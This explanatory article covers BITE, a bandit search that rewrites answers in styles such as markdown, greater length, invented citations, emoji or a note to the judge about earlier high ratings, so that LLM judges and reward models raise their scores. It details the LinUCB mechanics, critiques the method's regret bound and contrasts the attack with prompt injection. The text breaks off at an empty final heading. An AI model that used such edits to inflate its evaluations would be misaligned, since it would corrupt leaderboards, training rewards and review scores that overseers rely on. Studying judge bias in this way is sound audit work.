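# Bandit search over meaning-preserving text edits as a test of LLM judges and reward models

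## Judges, reward models and bandits: the background

Developers of AI systems need to grade far more text than people have time to read, so they often have a language model do the grading. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or fine-tuned to score an answer or to choose between two answers. A related tool, the reward model, learns from records of people's preferences to give any answer a single number. Either kind of evaluator should give the same score to two answers with the same meaning, but often doesn't. One way to measure the problem is to rewrite an answer repeatedly in different styles, submit each version and see how the score changes. Each submission takes time and money, so it helps to have an algorithm choose which kind of rewrite to try next. Such algorithms come from the study of multi-armed bandits, a field of statistics and machine learning that goes back to the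 1930s.

The main example of the method is BITE ("bias exploration and exploitation"), which Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Turning Bias into Bugs*. BITE has access only to the judge's scores.

### What a judge returns and what a reward model returns

In pointwise mode, a judge receives a question and one answer, and returns a grade on a fixed scale. Yang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9. In pairwise mode, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the answer under test, and returns a verdict of win, tie or lose. Yang and colleagues scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and mapped the five-point verdicts of one benchmark onto a range from +2 to −2. They also ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the two answers, because some judges favour the answer in a particular position.

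A judge maps its input to a probability distribution over the possible labels, so the same text can get a 6 on one occasion and a 7 on the next. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) adds a listwise mode, in which the judge ranks more than two candidates. In all three modes, the grading criteria are usually in the prompt, and the model's weights stay fixed while it grades.

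A reward model has no written criteria and no fixed scale. It is typically a language model with an extra output layer, which produces one real number at the end of the text, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Its training data consist of triples: a prompt, the response that an annotator preferred, and the response that the annotator rejected. Nobody has to say how good either response is in absolute terms. The standard way to get from such pairs to a number is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If *r*(*q*, *y*) is the reward for response *y* to prompt *q*, the model puts the probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ at

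$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(*q*, *y*₊) − *r*(*q*, *y*₋)), where *y*₊ is the preferred response and *y*₋ the rejected one. This amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

This formula depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference the same, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts about 88%. A test that uses rewrites should therefore measure the change from the original answer's reward.

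The formula also makes strong assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Preferences must be transitive and independent of the annotator, and one number must capture everything people care about in a response. The last assumption lets style affect the score. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the number reflects whatever aspects of a response the annotators used to judge the examples they saw. Annotators sometimes reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits their choices well will then reward confidence too, and the training loss does not separate that part of the score from the part that tracks correctness.

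### Where the scores go, and what should not move them

Chatbot leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto use LLM judges to compare models on fixed sets of questions. Developers also use judges to pick the better of two answers when building preference data. Reward models are used directly in training. Developers usually fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to steer a language model towards answers with high reward, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes.

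Peer review is a less settled case. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the organisers added one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Another conference, ICML 2026, ran a randomised trial that allowed some human reviewers limited help from language models and barred others from using them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) found almost no effect on paper scores. But the two groups differed less than intended, because 22.5% of the barred reviewers who answered a survey admitted to using a language model anyway.

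Neither conference let a machine set a paper's score. Pressure to allow this may grow, since King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also list vulnerability to manipulation as one of the concerns about AI review. Yang and colleagues also tested BITE on automated paper review, in a setting they describe as a possible future where several conferences share a single AI reviewer.

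In all these uses, the score is meant to reflect the content of the answer. If a rewrite raises the score without changing the content, the evaluator has measured something else. A model can then climb a leaderboard without getting better, or a preference dataset can mark an answer as better because of its presentation. Training compounds the error, because reinforcement learning teaches the model to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates.

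Formatting can help readers. A numbered list may make instructions easier to follow, so a judge that rewards it a little could be right. To check, researchers can ask people to judge the same pairs. In one such test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two human annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (the lightweight markup that produces headings, bold type and lists) and one in plain prose. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that readability explains only a small part of the judges' preference for markdown.

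Markdown is one of several known preferences. Judges also tend to give higher scores to longer answers, to answers that cite a source (even an invented one), to a cheerful tone and to emoji. Yang and colleagues collected eight such preferences from earlier research and turned each into a type of edit. The other three are appeals to popular opinion, interesting but irrelevant details, and JSON formatting. Some of these edits clearly stretch the definition of "meaning-preserving", and each rewrite needs its own test of whether it keeps the meaning. Reward models share at least the preference for longer answers, according to the research that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews.

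Evaluators' preferences vary a good deal. The fifth judge in the markdown test, GPT-4o, chose markdown 53% of the time, close to the human rate. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four models favoured longer responses and the fourth, Skywork, did not. An edit that works on one evaluator may have no effect on another. This variation is the reason to search for edits rather than use a fixed list, which would be enough if every judge had the same weaknesses.

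### Bandits from zero

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and must decide which lever to pull next. Each option is called an arm. In each of *T* rounds, the gambler picks one of *K* arms and sees only that arm's reward.

This requires a balance between exploitation (staying with the option that has given the best rewards so far) and exploration (trying options that might give better ones), as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) describe in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. A player who only exploits may settle on a mediocre arm after one lucky pull, while one who only explores keeps pulling arms they already know are bad.

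Regret measures how well a player handles the tension. Write μ(*a*) for the average reward of arm *a*, μ* for the average reward of the best arm, and *a*ₜ for the arm chosen in round *t*. Then, in the notation of Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*,

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}\,T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Regret is the total reward a player loses by not choosing the best arm in every round. Computing it requires each arm's true average reward, so nobody knows it exactly outside a simulation.

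A simple and well-studied rule for keeping regret low is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". The rule tries every arm once. After that, it always picks the arm *i* with the largest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where *x̄ᵢ* is the arm's average reward so far, *nᵢ* is the number of times the player has tried it, and *t* is the total number of tries so far. The first term favours arms that have paid well. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks each time the player tries the arm and grows slowly while the player tries others. An arm can thus win a round because it looks good or because it remains largely untested, and Slivkins points out that either is a sensible reason to choose it.

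Suppose the arms are three kinds of edit: making an answer longer, adding markdown and adding emoji. Each query applies one edit to the same original answer, submits the result to a judge and records the change in score. UCB1 requires rewards between 0 and 1. If no single edit moves the score by more than two points either way, we can rescale the change by adding 2 and dividing by 4, so a gain of one point becomes 0.75 and no change becomes 0.5. The scores below are invented, and the three middle columns give each arm's UCB1 value before the choice.

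| Query | Longer | Markdown | Emoji | Edit chosen | Score change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | Longer | +1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | – | – | – | Markdown | +2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | – | – | – | Emoji | −1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 2.48 | 1.73 | Markdown | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.42 | 1.93 | 1.92 | Longer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.89 | 2.02 | 2.04 | Emoji | −1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 1.59 | Markdown | | |

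Before query 4 the rule has tried each edit once, so the three bonuses are equal (√(2 ln 3) ≈ 1.48) and the rule picks markdown, which has the highest average. Markdown's second result is disappointing, and the rule picks the longer version for query 5. For query 6 it picks emoji, which has the lowest average but has been tried only once. Emoji's bonus is therefore 1.79, against 1.27 for the others, which is just enough to give it the highest total. After a second bad result emoji falls well behind, and the rule picks markdown for query 7.

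After six queries, UCB1 has tried each edit twice, as a fixed rotation would. Suppose the averages it has observed are the true ones, at +0.5 points for length, +1 for markdown and −1 for emoji. Its regret so far is then 5 points, the same as the average for random choice. Over 25 queries, the budget that Yang and colleagues gave BITE, UCB1 would do better. If every query returned exactly its arm's average, it would try markdown 11 times, length 9 times and emoji 5 times, for a regret of 14.5 points, against about 20.8 for random choice. This improvement is modest and depends on how the scores are scaled. On a scale from 1 to 9, an edit could move the score by up to eight points in either direction. Rescaling for that full range would shrink the differences between arms so much that UCB1 would spread its 25 queries almost evenly.

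The mathematical guarantee is no help at this size. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected regret after *n* rounds is at most

$$8\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{j}\Delta_j,$$

where Δᵢ is the gap between the best arm's average and that of arm *i*. The bound grows only with the logarithm of *n*, which is excellent over thousands of rounds. For the three edits and 25 queries it comes to about 260 in rescaled units, whereas choosing emoji every single time would cost only 12.5. With so few queries, only experiments can show whether a bandit beats random choice.

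The proof also requires each arm's expected reward to stay the same regardless of what has happened before. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015) call this stationarity one of the strongest assumptions in most bandit models in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*. The example satisfies it by starting from the same original answer each time and assuming the judge never changes. But BITE starts many of its edits from versions it has already edited, and a second round of lengthening may well earn a smaller reward than the first.

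### Auditors, contestants and prompt injection

An auditor could run this search to learn which changes of style move a judge's score, and by how much, so that the owner can fix the judge or users can discount its scores. A contestant could run it to get a high score for one particular answer. Yang and colleagues consider both uses. Their threat model describes an adversary who inflates scores through a limited number of queries, and their impact statement calls the work a "diagnostic audit" of current evaluation methods.

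The same search suits a contestant better than an auditor. A contestant needs only one version that scores well, and a lucky grade is as useful as a deserved one if the platform lets it stand. An auditor needs a fair estimate for every kind of edit, including the harmless ones, but a bandit spends few queries on arms that look poor. In the 25-query example, emoji gets five tries, too few for a reliable estimate if the judge is noisy. Burtini and colleagues note that bandits are generally better at finding the best option than at comparing options. An auditor who wants the full comparison may do better to give each edit the same number of queries, or to use the bandit to find suspicious edits and then test those again on fresh questions.

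Both uses differ from prompt injection, in which the submitted text contains instructions for the judge, such as to ignore its grading criteria. A successful injection replaces the judge's task, whereas after a style edit the judge still does its original task but grades the answer too generously. The difference matters for defence because a filter can look for instructions, and an answer with more headings and a warmer tone contains none. BITE's appeal to popular opinion is close to prompt injection, since it can be a note that earlier evaluators rated the answer highly. Such a note gives no instructions, but it is addressed to the judge and is irrelevant to the question.

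## How the search chooses its next edit

BITE starts with a question, an answer and the judge's score for that answer. It then has 25 rounds to find a version of the answer that scores higher. BITE uses a bandit only to choose the edit in each round. The rest of the search would work the same way with randomly chosen edits, so researchers can measure what the bandit adds.

### One round

Yang and colleagues keep the best versions found so far in a candidate pool. The pool holds at most *M* = 3 versions (the paper writes *K* for both this number and the number of edits), and at first it contains only the original answer. Each round has seven steps:

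1. BITE draws one version from the pool at random, with equal chances for each. This version is the parent.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the parent into a vector of *d* = 384 numbers, which serves as the context.
3. The bandit algorithm, LinUCB, computes an index for each of the *K* = 8 kinds of edit and picks the edit with the highest index.
4. A helper model, Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B, rewrites the parent in the chosen style.
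5. The judge scores the new version.
6. BITE subtracts the parent's score from the new score. The difference is the reward, and LinUCB uses it to update its estimate for the chosen edit.
7. The new version joins the pool. If the pool now has four versions, BITE drops the one with the lowest score.

The parent's score is already recorded, so each round needs one score query, and a full search needs 26, including one for the original answer. In pairwise mode, the judge evaluates each pair in both orders, which doubles the total to 52. The choice of helper seems to matter little. In one test, replacing the helper with GPT-4.1-Nano changed the average score lift by less than 0.2 points.

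The search returns the highest score from any round or from the original answer, so the result can never fall below the starting score.

### The LinUCB index

Li, Chu and colleagues introduced LinUCB in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). They used it to choose which article to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. The arms were articles, the context described the visitor, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

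LinUCB assumes that each edit's expected reward is a linear function of the context. For edit *b* and context vector *x*, this reward is *x*ᵀθ_b, where θ_b is an unknown vector of 384 coefficients. Each edit has its own coefficients, so a result for markdown doesn't change the estimate for emoji.

BITE stores a matrix *A*_b and a vector *v*_b for each edit. At the start of a search, *A*_b is the identity matrix and *v*_b is zero. When BITE uses edit *b* in round *t*, with context *x*ₜ and reward *r*ₜ, it makes two updates:

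$$A_b \leftarrow A_b + x_t x_t^{\top}, \qquad v_b \leftarrow v_b + r_t x_t.$$

The matrix records the contexts in which BITE has tried the edit, and the vector adds up those contexts weighted by their rewards. The estimate of the coefficients is

$$\hat\theta_b = A_b^{-1} v_b.$$

This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero when data are scarce. The index is then

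$$x_t^{\top}\hat\theta_b + a\sqrt{x_t^{\top}A_b^{-1}x_t}.$$

As in UCB1, the first term is a predicted reward and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is large when BITE has rarely tried the edit in similar contexts. The user sets the exploration weight, *a*.

The bonus doesn't include the reward, so it shrinks as BITE uses the edit, even if the judge returns random scores. Yang and colleagues plotted the bonus over the 25 rounds and called its smooth fall for every judge "direct and unambiguous evidence" of learning, but the fall shows only that BITE has been trying edits.

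### A search with a constant context

The formulas become much simpler if the context is the same vector of length 1 in every round. After *n* uses of an edit, *A*_b is the identity plus *n* copies of *xx*ᵀ, and so *A*_b⁻¹*x* = *x*/(*n* + 1). If the average reward of those uses is *r̄*, the index is

$$\frac{n\,\bar r}{n+1} + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

This is a bandit without context, as Li and colleagues point out for the general case, but it differs from UCB1 in three ways. LinUCB divides the sum of an edit's rewards by *n* + 1 instead of *n*, as if the edit had already been tried once with zero reward. Its bonus for an edit does not grow while that edit goes untried. It can also repeat one edit before it has tried the others.

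With *a* = 1, the index takes these values:

| Times tried | Average reward −1 | Average reward 0 | Average reward +0.5 | Average reward +1 | Average reward +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.71 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 1.91 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

An untried edit has an index of 1.00. An edit that gained one point on its only try has 1.21, and one that gained nothing has 0.71. The search therefore switches to an untried edit after a failure, but repeats its first successful edit before trying the rest.

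The next table shows seven rounds of such a search, with invented scores. The original answer has a score of 6. When untried edits tie, the search tries lengthening first and markdown second.

| Round | Edit | Index before | Parent's score | New score | Reward | Index after | Scores in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer | 1.00 | 6 | 7 | +1 | 1.21 | 7, 6 |
| 2 | Longer | 1.21 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.91 | 7, 7, 6 |
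| 3 | Markdown | 1.00 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 1.71 | 8, 7, 7 |
| 4 | Markdown | 1.71 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.24 | 8, 8, 7 |
| 5 | Markdown | 1.24 | 7 | 8 | +1 | 1.25 | 8, 8, 8 |
| 6 | Markdown | 1.25 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.05 | 8, 8, 8 |
| 7 | Markdown | 1.05 | 8 | 7 | −1 | 0.74 | 8, 8, 8 |

After seven rounds, more than a quarter of its budget, the search had tried two of the eight edits. Following a two-point gain in round 3, it repeated the markdown edit for four rounds without raising the best score again. It tried a third edit in round 8. UCB1 would have tried seven different edits in the first seven rounds.

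Chance has a large influence on which edit the search chooses. All eight edits tie in the first round, and the published algorithm has no rule for breaking the tie. If the code takes the first edit on its list, as many software libraries would, every search starts with the same edit, which is also the first that can be repeated.

The rewards in the table add up to 3, although the best version is only 2 points above the original. The sum is higher because BITE compares each new version with its parent, so two different edits of the original can each earn a reward for the same improvement. Yang and colleagues define the bandit's goal as the largest total reward, but someone trying to raise a score cares about the best version. The same edits usually serve both goals. The goals can conflict when one edit reliably gives a small gain and another usually fails but sometimes gives a large one.

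### Setting the exploration weight

How soon the search settles on a success depends on *a*. By the formula above, an edit with average reward *r̄* beats an untried edit as long as

$$\bar r\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right) > a.$$

The search repeats an edit immediately if its first try raises the score by more than about 0.59*a* points. A gain of one point is enough when *a* = 1, but when *a* = 4 it takes three points if the judge gives whole-number scores. The search never switches to an untried edit while the current one averages a gain of at least *a* points per try, though such a run can't last long on a scale that stops at 9.

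BITE uses the raw change in score as its reward, so the right weight depends on the scale of the scores. In pairwise mode with win, tie and lose verdicts, an edit can gain at most 2 points, so a weight of 4 would make BITE try all eight edits before repeating any. Turning one of the two comparisons from a loss into a tie would gain half a point, which is just too little for an immediate repeat with a weight of 1. Arena-Hard-Auto's five-point verdicts allow gains of up to 4 points, and a 4-point gain would cause an immediate repeat even with a weight of 4. Dividing the rewards by the width of the scale would reduce this dependence.

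Yang and colleagues report the number of rounds, the pool size, the helper and the embedding model, but no value for the weight *a*. This omission makes the method hard to reproduce and its results hard to explain. BITE would behave like the search in the table if *a* were small, but if *a* were very large, the bonuses would outweigh the rewards and BITE would rotate through the edits. The weight in the paper's regret theorem would be large enough to cause this rotation, since it comes to more than 100 with 384 dimensions, eight edits, 25 rounds and judge noise of about one point.

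Li and colleagues also warned that the weight from their theory might be too large in practice. They tuned it on a day of Yahoo traffic, about 4.7 million events, before running their main test. LinUCB missed good articles when the weight was too small and wasted visits on poor ones when it was too large. BITE's users can't tune the weight within a 25-round search, but they could tune it on a separate set of questions.

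### What the context adds

BITE's context stays nearly constant within a single search because of the embedding model that produces it.

That model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, free model that converts text into vectors. According to its Hugging Face model card, its developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts. Given one text from a pair, the model had to pick out the other from a random selection. Some pairs had much the same meaning but different wording, such as duplicate questions from online forums, or long sentences and their shortened versions. To match these, the model had to give them similar vectors, so it learned to ignore much of the style.

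The embedding is an awkward choice of context for BITE because it should capture meaning and ignore style, which is the only thing the edits should change. If the edits and the embedding both worked perfectly, the context would never change during a search.

The model also ignores the end of a long answer, because by default it cuts its input after 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 English words. Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers, which makes the model's software, explained the limit in a reply in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. The training texts were shorter than 256 word pieces, and in tests the model did worse with longer inputs than with the same inputs cut short. When BITE adds an invented citation to the end of a long answer, the citation falls beyond the cut and the context doesn't change.

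To check that BITE preserves meaning, Yang and colleagues used the same embedding model to compare the vector of each original answer with that of its final version. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.92 on AlpacaEval and 0.91 on Arena-Hard-Auto. These figures are for the answers alone, and the vectors in a search are probably closer because every context also includes the same question.

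A similarity of 0.91 hardly changes the worked example. Suppose BITE has tried an edit once, with reward *r*, and the current context has cosine similarity *c* to the context of that try. The index is then

$$\frac{c\,r}{2} + a\sqrt{1-\frac{c^2}{2}}.$$

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.91, an edit that gained one point has an index of 1.22, compared with 1.21 for a constant context. An edit that gained nothing has an index of 0.77 instead of 0.71, and an untried edit still has 1.00. Some answers moved further than average, but the three edits rank in the same order even at a similarity of 0.6.

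Twenty-five rounds also provide too little data to learn from the differences that remain, because they allow about three tries per edit and each edit has 384 coefficients. Li and colleagues described each visitor with six numbers and ran their main test on about 36 million events. BITE uses the version of LinUCB in which options share no coefficients. With all the data, that version's click rate was about 13% higher than that of a bandit without context. When the algorithms learned from only 1% of the data, the advantage fell to about 2%, while a version in which the articles share some coefficients kept an advantage of about 9%.

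As published, BITE takes a single question as its input and starts with fresh matrices each time. The context would be more useful if BITE kept its estimates from one question to the next, because questions differ far more than versions of one answer do. LinUCB could perhaps learn that emoji work for cooking advice but not for legal questions, and 400 questions at 25 rounds each would provide 10,000 rounds of data. Starting fresh also fits poorly with the paper's peer-review scenario, where an attacker would study a shared judge over several rounds of submissions.

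The parent's score and a list of the edits already made might help more, even within a single search. An answer with a score of 9 can't gain from any edit, and a second conversion to JSON is unlikely to do much. But the context includes neither the score nor the edits, so LinUCB can only infer them from a vector that mostly describes the topic.

For these reasons, LinUCB in BITE probably behaves much like a simple bandit without context. Yang and colleagues compared it with random choice but not with a simple bandit, so any advantage they found can't be credited to the context.

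### Earlier searches that used only scores

Researchers were already searching for edits that change a model's output before LLM judges became common. They often targeted text classifiers, which assign a text to one of several categories, and replaced words with near-synonyms. Many of these attacks ranked the words by importance and replaced them in that order, changing each word at most once.

*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) instead uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next text to test. Their model learned which word positions mattered most. The search could also revisit earlier choices, so it could reach many more combinations than a search that goes through the words once in a fixed order. For ten words with five options each,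 a fixed-order search considers 41 of almost ten million possible texts. Their attack succeeded more often than earlier methods, with fewer queries and fewer changed words.

Their search had two advantages over BITE's. First, the classifier returned a precise number for each category, so the search could detect a small improvement even when a substitution failed. A judge that scores in whole points often gives the same score after such an edit. Second, replacing a given word with a given synonym always produces the same text, whereas each of BITE's arms covers a range of possible rewrites, because its helper may carry out the same kind of edit well one time and badly another.

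The closest precedent for BITE's loop is mutation-based fuzzing, a software testing method. A program called a fuzzer takes an input from a collection, alters it slightly and runs the software under test on the result. If the altered input reaches a new part of the code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. BITE's pool corresponds to this collection, its edits to the alterations, and its score queries to the test runs.

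*Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) treated 16 kinds of alteration as the arms of a bandit. Thompson sampling, an alternative to UCB, guides the choice by drawing a random value for each arm from the range that the arm's past results make plausible. A later fuzzer, CMFuzz, was even more similar to BITE, because it used LinUCB to choose the alteration, with the input as the context, according to Koike, Katsura and colleagues (2022) in *SLOPT*.

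Koike and colleagues designed SLOPT to address a problem that both of these fuzzers shared. Fuzzers often make several kinds of alteration at once, so nobody can tell which one led to a discovery. SLOPT uses one kind at a time, as BITE does. It also uses a little context. The best number of alterations depended on the length of the input, so SLOPT chooses that number with separate bandits for inputs of different lengths. BITE could similarly use separate bandits for different ranges of the parent's score, and would then have a handful of cases to learn about instead of 384 coefficients per edit. SLOPT reached more code than the standard fuzzer it was built on in all ten programs of one benchmark, though a fuzzer can run for 24 hours and so has far more rounds to learn from than BITE does.

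A system called SEFZ applies the same idea to edits by a language model. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, used it to test whether AI agents follow the safety rules in their "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. A language model rewrites harmless user requests, and a Thompson sampling bandit chooses the kind of rewrite. The reward depends on how close the agent came to breaking a rule. Without the bandit, SEFZ found about 35% fewer violations, so a bandit can help with this kind of edit even without a context vector. But SEFZ runs each request several times and combines the results, because an agent may respond differently to the same words. In pointwise mode, BITE scores each new version only once, and a lucky score remains the baseline for later edits.

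## What the theory guarantees when the reward is not linear

LinUCB assumes that rewards are linear, but there is no reason to expect this of an LLM judge, and Yang and colleagues call the judge's true reward function "likely highly non-linear". They therefore proved a regret bound that allows for errors in the linear model, but the bound is far too large to be informative about a 25-round search. Other theorems show more clearly when a wrong linear model causes problems. They suggest that non-linearity matters little within a single search, but could matter a lot if BITE learned one policy for many questions.

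### Theorem 5.1

In the paper's model, edit *b*ₜ applied in context *x*ₜ earns the reward

$$y_t = x_t^{\top}\theta_{b_t} + m_t(b_t) + \eta_t.$$

The first term is the linear prediction, *m*ₜ is the error of that prediction, and ηₜ is noise with an average of zero. The noise has scale ν, meaning large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation ν. Each context has length at most 1. BITE's embedding model meets this condition because it rescales every vector to length 1, according to a copy of its model card on Hugging Face. Each edit's coefficient vector has length at most *S*, so the linear prediction adds or subtracts at most *S* points.

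The misspecification level ζ is the root mean square of the errors over all rounds, or any number known to be larger:

$$\zeta \ge \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t(b_t)^2}.$$

This is less strict than the worst-case limit in most of the literature. For example, if the linear prediction is two points off in one of 25 rounds and exact in the others, ζ is only 0.4.

Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

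$$dK\sqrt{T} + \zeta\,dK\,T,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, provided that LinUCB uses the exploration weight

$$a = \nu\sqrt{dK\ln(1+T) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + S + \zeta\sqrt{T}\sqrt{2dK\ln(1+T)}.$$

When the linear model is exact, only the first part of the bound remains. It grows with √*T*, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. When the model has errors, the second part grows in proportion to *T*, so the average loss may never reach zero.

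The weight includes ζ, so the user must know the size of the errors before the search starts. Nobody knows this for a judge they can only query, and measuring it would take many more queries than the search itself.

The theorem also measures regret against the linear predictions instead of the judge's actual scores:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_b x_t^{\top}\theta_b - x_t^{\top}\theta_{b_t}\Big).$$

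Suppose the linear model predicts a gain of 1 point for markdown and 0.5 points for emoji, but the judge really gives 1 point for markdown and 2 for emoji. A search that always chooses markdown has no regret by this definition, though emoji would earn one more point in every round. Its ζ is also zero, because ζ counts errors only for the edits that the search chose. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that LinUCB will find the edit the judge scores highest. If the predictions for all edits are within ε points of the truth, the real regret can exceed the theorem's regret by at most 2ε*T*. If ε is half a point, that is up to 25 more points over 25 rounds.

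### How the proof works

The proof adapts a standard analysis of linear bandits that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published in 2011. It begins by joining the eight coefficient vectors into one long vector Θ with *dK* = 3,072 entries. Each round's context goes into the block of entries that belongs to the chosen edit, with zeros everywhere else, which gives a long vector ξₜ. The eight regressions thus become a single one, with the matrix *V*ₜ = *I* + Σξₛξₛᵀ. The error of its estimate satisfies

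$$V_t(\hat\Theta_t - \Theta) = \sum_{s\le t}\eta_s\xi_s + \sum_{s\le t} m_s\xi_s - \Theta.$$

The three terms on the right come from the noise, the misspecification and ridge regression's shrinkage towards zero. The proof bounds each in turn, using √(*z*ᵀ*V*ₜ⁻¹*z*) as the length of a vector *z*.

For the noise term, an inequality from the 2011 analysis gives a limit of ν√(ln det *V*ₜ + 2 ln(1/δ)), which holds in all rounds at once with probability 1 − δ. If the model were exact, this limit plus *S* for the third term would define a confidence ellipsoid, a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true coefficients. Misspecification makes the ellipsoid larger. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most

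$$\sqrt{\sum_{s} m_s^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s}\xi_s^{\top}V_t^{-1}\xi_s} \;\le\; \zeta\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{2\ln\det V_t}.$$

Adding the three limits and replacing ln det *V*ₜ with an upper limit of *dK* ln(1 + *T*) gives the exploration weight *a*. Every estimated reward is then within *a* × *u* of the true linear reward, where *u* = √(*x*ᵀ*A*_b⁻¹*x*) measures the uncertainty about that edit.

An edit's index is its estimated reward plus *a* × *u*, so the index is never lower than the edit's linear reward. LinUCB chooses the edit with the highest index, which must be at least the linear reward of the best edit. The chosen edit's linear reward is at most 2*a* × *u* below its index, so in any round it is also at most 2*a* × *u* below the best edit's linear reward.

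The last step adds up the uncertainties. Each round multiplies the determinant of *V* by 1 + *u*², so a long run of large uncertainties would make the determinant grow very fast. Since its logarithm can't exceed *dK* ln(1 + *T*), the sum of the squared uncertainties can't exceed twice that amount. Researchers call this the elliptical potential argument. A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz then gives

$$R_T \le 2a\sqrt{2dKT\ln(1+T)}.$$

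### The bound for a 25-round search

BITE has *d* = 384, *K* = 8 and *T* = 25. Suppose the judge's noise is about one point (ν = 1), *S* = 1 and the linear model is perfect (ζ = 0). At 95% confidence, the exploration weight is then about 101 and the regret bound about 143,000 points. But two edits of the same answer can't differ by more than eight points on a scale from 1 to 9, so the regret over 25 rounds can't exceed 200 points. The bound would drop below eight points per round only after about 475 million rounds.

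The proof first obtains *dK* ln(1 + *T*/*dK*), which is about 25, and then loosens it to *dK* ln(1 + *T*), which is about 10,000. Using the smaller quantity reduces the weight to 6.6 and the bound to about 460, still more than twice the possible maximum. Even with this weight, an edit would need to gain four points on its first try for LinUCB to repeat it immediately.

Errors in the linear model make the published bound much worse. A model error (ζ) of 0.1 points adds about 71 to the weight and about 100,000 to the bound. But following predictions that are always within 0.1 points of the truth would lose at most 0.2 points per round, or 5 points in a full search.

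Much of this excess comes from how BITE's proof handles the misspecification term. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) and *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) limit this term to ζ√*T*, without the extra factor for the number of dimensions. The same limit is valid in BITE's proof. It would reduce what a ζ of 0.1 adds to the bound from 100,000 points to about 700, and this part of the bound would grow with √(*dK*) instead of *dK*. Zanette and colleagues also require the user to know the size of the errors in advance.

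The results of Zhang and colleagues apply to BITE, although Yang and colleagues write that it is unclear whether those results extend to a model with separate coefficients for each edit. Yang and colleagues' first step joins the eight vectors into one, which turns BITE into an ordinary linear bandit. That bandit has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the results weak.

### What a wrong linear model costs

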